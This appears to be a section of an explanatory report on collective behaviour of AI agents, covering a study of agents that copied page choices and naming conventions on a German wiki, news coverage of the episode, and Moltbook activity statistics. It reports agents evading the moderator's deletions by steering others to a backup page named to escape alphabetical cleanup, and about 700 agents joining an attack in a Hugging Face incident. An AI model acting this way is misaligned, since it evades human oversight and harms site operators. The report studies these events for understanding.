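Almost all the activity in the studied population took place in one week, and 505 new usernames appeared on June 16 alone. For usernames with more than one edit, the median time between the first and last was two hours. Their pages lasted a median of about 15 days before the site's moderator deleted them, which is about 180 times as long, so agents could read advice from many others that were no longer running.

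The wiki had no useful index, and 88% of its pages had no links from other pages. A newcomer could start a page, guess the name of an existing one or look at the list of recent edits. When agents added to a page that was new to them, 89% of the time they chose one from the latest 100 entries in this list. A page that took up a fifth of those entries had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen next. How often a page appeared in the list affected this choice much more than how many agents had already used it.

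De Marzo and colleagues built a simple model of these choices. Whenever a simulated agent needs a page it has not used before, it starts a new one with probability 0.26, the rate in the real record. Otherwise it picks a random entry from the last 100 edits. Each edit puts its page back at the top of the list, which makes another visit more likely. The model produces nearly the same concentration of agents as the record:

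| Usernames that met on a page | Pages in the record | Pages in the model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

A few pages can therefore attract many agents even if none of the agents judges which pages are useful.

### How names and wording spread

The agents also had to choose usernames. They combined words and abbreviations into names such as Sector61ScoutJan12, and the 1,201 names contained only 256 different pieces. "Open" appeared in 432 of them and "Agent" in 295. If 20% of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it. This pattern is close to the random copying in the voter model, and weaker than the tendency to follow the majority that many agents showed in experiments.

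The model of naming has one adjustable number, the innovation rate. Each newcomer combines three pieces. For each piece, it copies one at random from the last 30 names with probability 0.93 and invents a new one with probability 0.07. About 20% of names therefore contain at least one new piece:

1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.20

For the whole population, the model gives

1,201 names × 3 pieces × 0.07 ≈ 252 different pieces

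This is very close to the actual 256, but De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7% rate partly to match that number and the count of the most common piece (477 in the model, 432 in the record). That rate also reproduces how many pieces were common, occasional or rare, which is better evidence than either count.

About two of the five most popular name pieces changed from one day to the next. "Watcher" was common on June 17, "Feb" on June 18, and "Scout" and "OECD" on June 20. Under random copying, a piece can become popular because it appears several times among the last 30 names by chance, and it can fade by chance too. On June 16 there were 505 newcomers, enough to replace all 30 names in view about 17 times.

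Copying may not explain every fashion. The OECD, an international organization that publishes economic statistics, was one of the sources for the test questions, so agents that received OECD questions on the same day could have put "OECD" in their names without seeing another agent do so.

Words that the agents invented on the wiki are stronger evidence, because a newcomer was unlikely to produce them independently. De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 choices between two forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. They describe the probability of writing form A as

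P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) · ρ

Here ρ is A's share of the examples in view, μ_A is the chance that an agent uses A when it sees only B, and μ_B is the chance that it uses B when it sees only A. For "R4", μ_A is about 0.05. If μ_B were 0.04 and 80% of the examples on a page were "R4", a newcomer would write "R4" about 78% of the time.

For invented terms, the two chances added up to 0.09 on average, so agents mostly followed what they saw. For habits such as capitalization, they added up to 0.28, because agents more often kept their usual style. When the page and the recent edits elsewhere favored different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time, so each page tended to keep its own style and the wiki as a whole never became uniform.

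This also made the agents easy to influence. Anyone who wrote on the right page first could set a convention for later agents, at least for terms those agents had no habit of using in a particular way. The evidence of copying is good but indirect. The text visible to the agents predicts what they wrote, but there is no record of what each agent read.

### The human response to the wiki agents

The moderator started deleting pages in June. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, an agent noticed on June 19 that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and directed others to a backup page whose name began with Z. Only 292 of 4,024 pages, or 7%, had been permanently removed when the agents' activity ended on June 22, and most of the cleanup came afterward.

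Outside researchers found the activity in late August and published their findings on September 4, which was 103 days after the first edits and 74 days after the last. Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had known for weeks, but the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

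The full extent of this activity is still unclear. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. In the separate Hugging Face incident of July 2026, METR and Redwood Research staff investigated a group in which about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack.

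### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents can post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. It opened on January 27, 2026, and Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed the site until October 6 and collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 185,000 active agents.

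The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 12% of them ever posted or commented. Weekly activity peaked at about 124,000 agents during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. By October, only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

Although a language model can write a comment in seconds, discussions on Moltbook developed over hours. To measure how quickly they faded, De Marzo and colleagues compared each post's total number of comments, N, at half-hour intervals:

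γ(t) = average of [N(t) ÷ N(t − 30 minutes)] − 1

On Moltbook, the relative growth of a post's comment count fell, on average, roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier research had found on Twitter. A post that goes from 20 comments to 22 in half an hour has a relative growth of 0.1. Under inverse proportion, growth after ten hours would be a tenth of growth after one hour, but the curve that best fits the Moltbook data is steeper and gives about a seventeenth. Most posts stopped receiving comments within a few hours, while a few stayed active for days. How often agents visited the site and which posts it showed them probably mattered more than how fast they wrote.

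Some patterns differed from those among people. A discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including arguments that attract replies but few upvotes, but did not find the cause. Replies also rarely formed long exchanges. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically had only three levels.

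It is uncertain how much of this activity came from agents acting independently. The security company Wiz found in February that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. People also wrote their agents' initial instructions, and the site did not stop them from posting through an agent's account or creating accounts with a script. Spam was so common that 0.8% of posts held about half of the collected comments. The researchers excluded those posts from their analysis.

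De Marzo and colleagues consider it implausible that people directed most individual posts, because there were so many. But if the number of operators stayed at 17,000, they averaged between five and six posts and comments each per day, which a person could write by hand. It seems unlikely that thousands of people did this for eight months, but the volume alone does not rule it out.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign that Moltbook's agents were developing a common culture, a result it calls "scalability without socialization". The overall mix of topics and meanings soon stabilised, but individual agents hardly changed in response to one another. No agents kept a leading position for long, and the community did not develop lasting points of reference.

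### Speed, numbers, shared training and a lasting medium

People could not intervene in the sub-second price changes mainly because the changes happened too fast. How long people took to discover what had happened depended more on who kept records and who examined them than on speed. The public did not learn of the shortest events for more than four years, but learned of the much slower wiki agents after about three months. Outsiders could study Moltbook within weeks because its posts were public from the start.

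Fast agents also made rapid turnover possible on the wiki, but the copying models do not include thinking speed. They depend only on the order in which agents arrive and what they can see, so the models would predict the same crowded pages and changing names if 1,201 people arrived in the same order and copied in the same way. De Marzo and colleagues note that a similar innovation rate fits the turnover of human first names, which takes years. The agents' fashions changed in a day because hundreds of newcomers arrived each day.

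Large numbers alone are not enough to produce shared conventions. Moltbook had about 150 times as many active agents as the studied wiki population but developed less common ground. The wiki agents were working on the same test, so they had good reason to use words that others would understand. Thousands of operators gave Moltbook's agents different instructions and no common task. The comparison is uncontrolled, but it suggests that a shared purpose matters more than group size.

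Shared training can make agents behave alike even if they never communicate. It probably explains much of the wiki agents' capitalization and number formatting, which they often kept even when the page used a different style. It is a poor explanation for the terms they invented, since agents with similar training used different terms on different pages. Trading programs can also act together without communicating if many of them follow the same few strategies, as in Johnson and colleagues' model.

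The wiki's conventions outlasted the agents only because the pages stayed up. If the moderator had deleted each page within an hour, agents in the same group could still have helped one another, but later groups would have found little to copy, however fast the earlier groups wrote. Text also has to stay where agents will notice it. Agents on the wiki mostly ignored pages that had dropped out of the recent edits, and most Moltbook posts stopped getting comments within hours, though they were still on the site.
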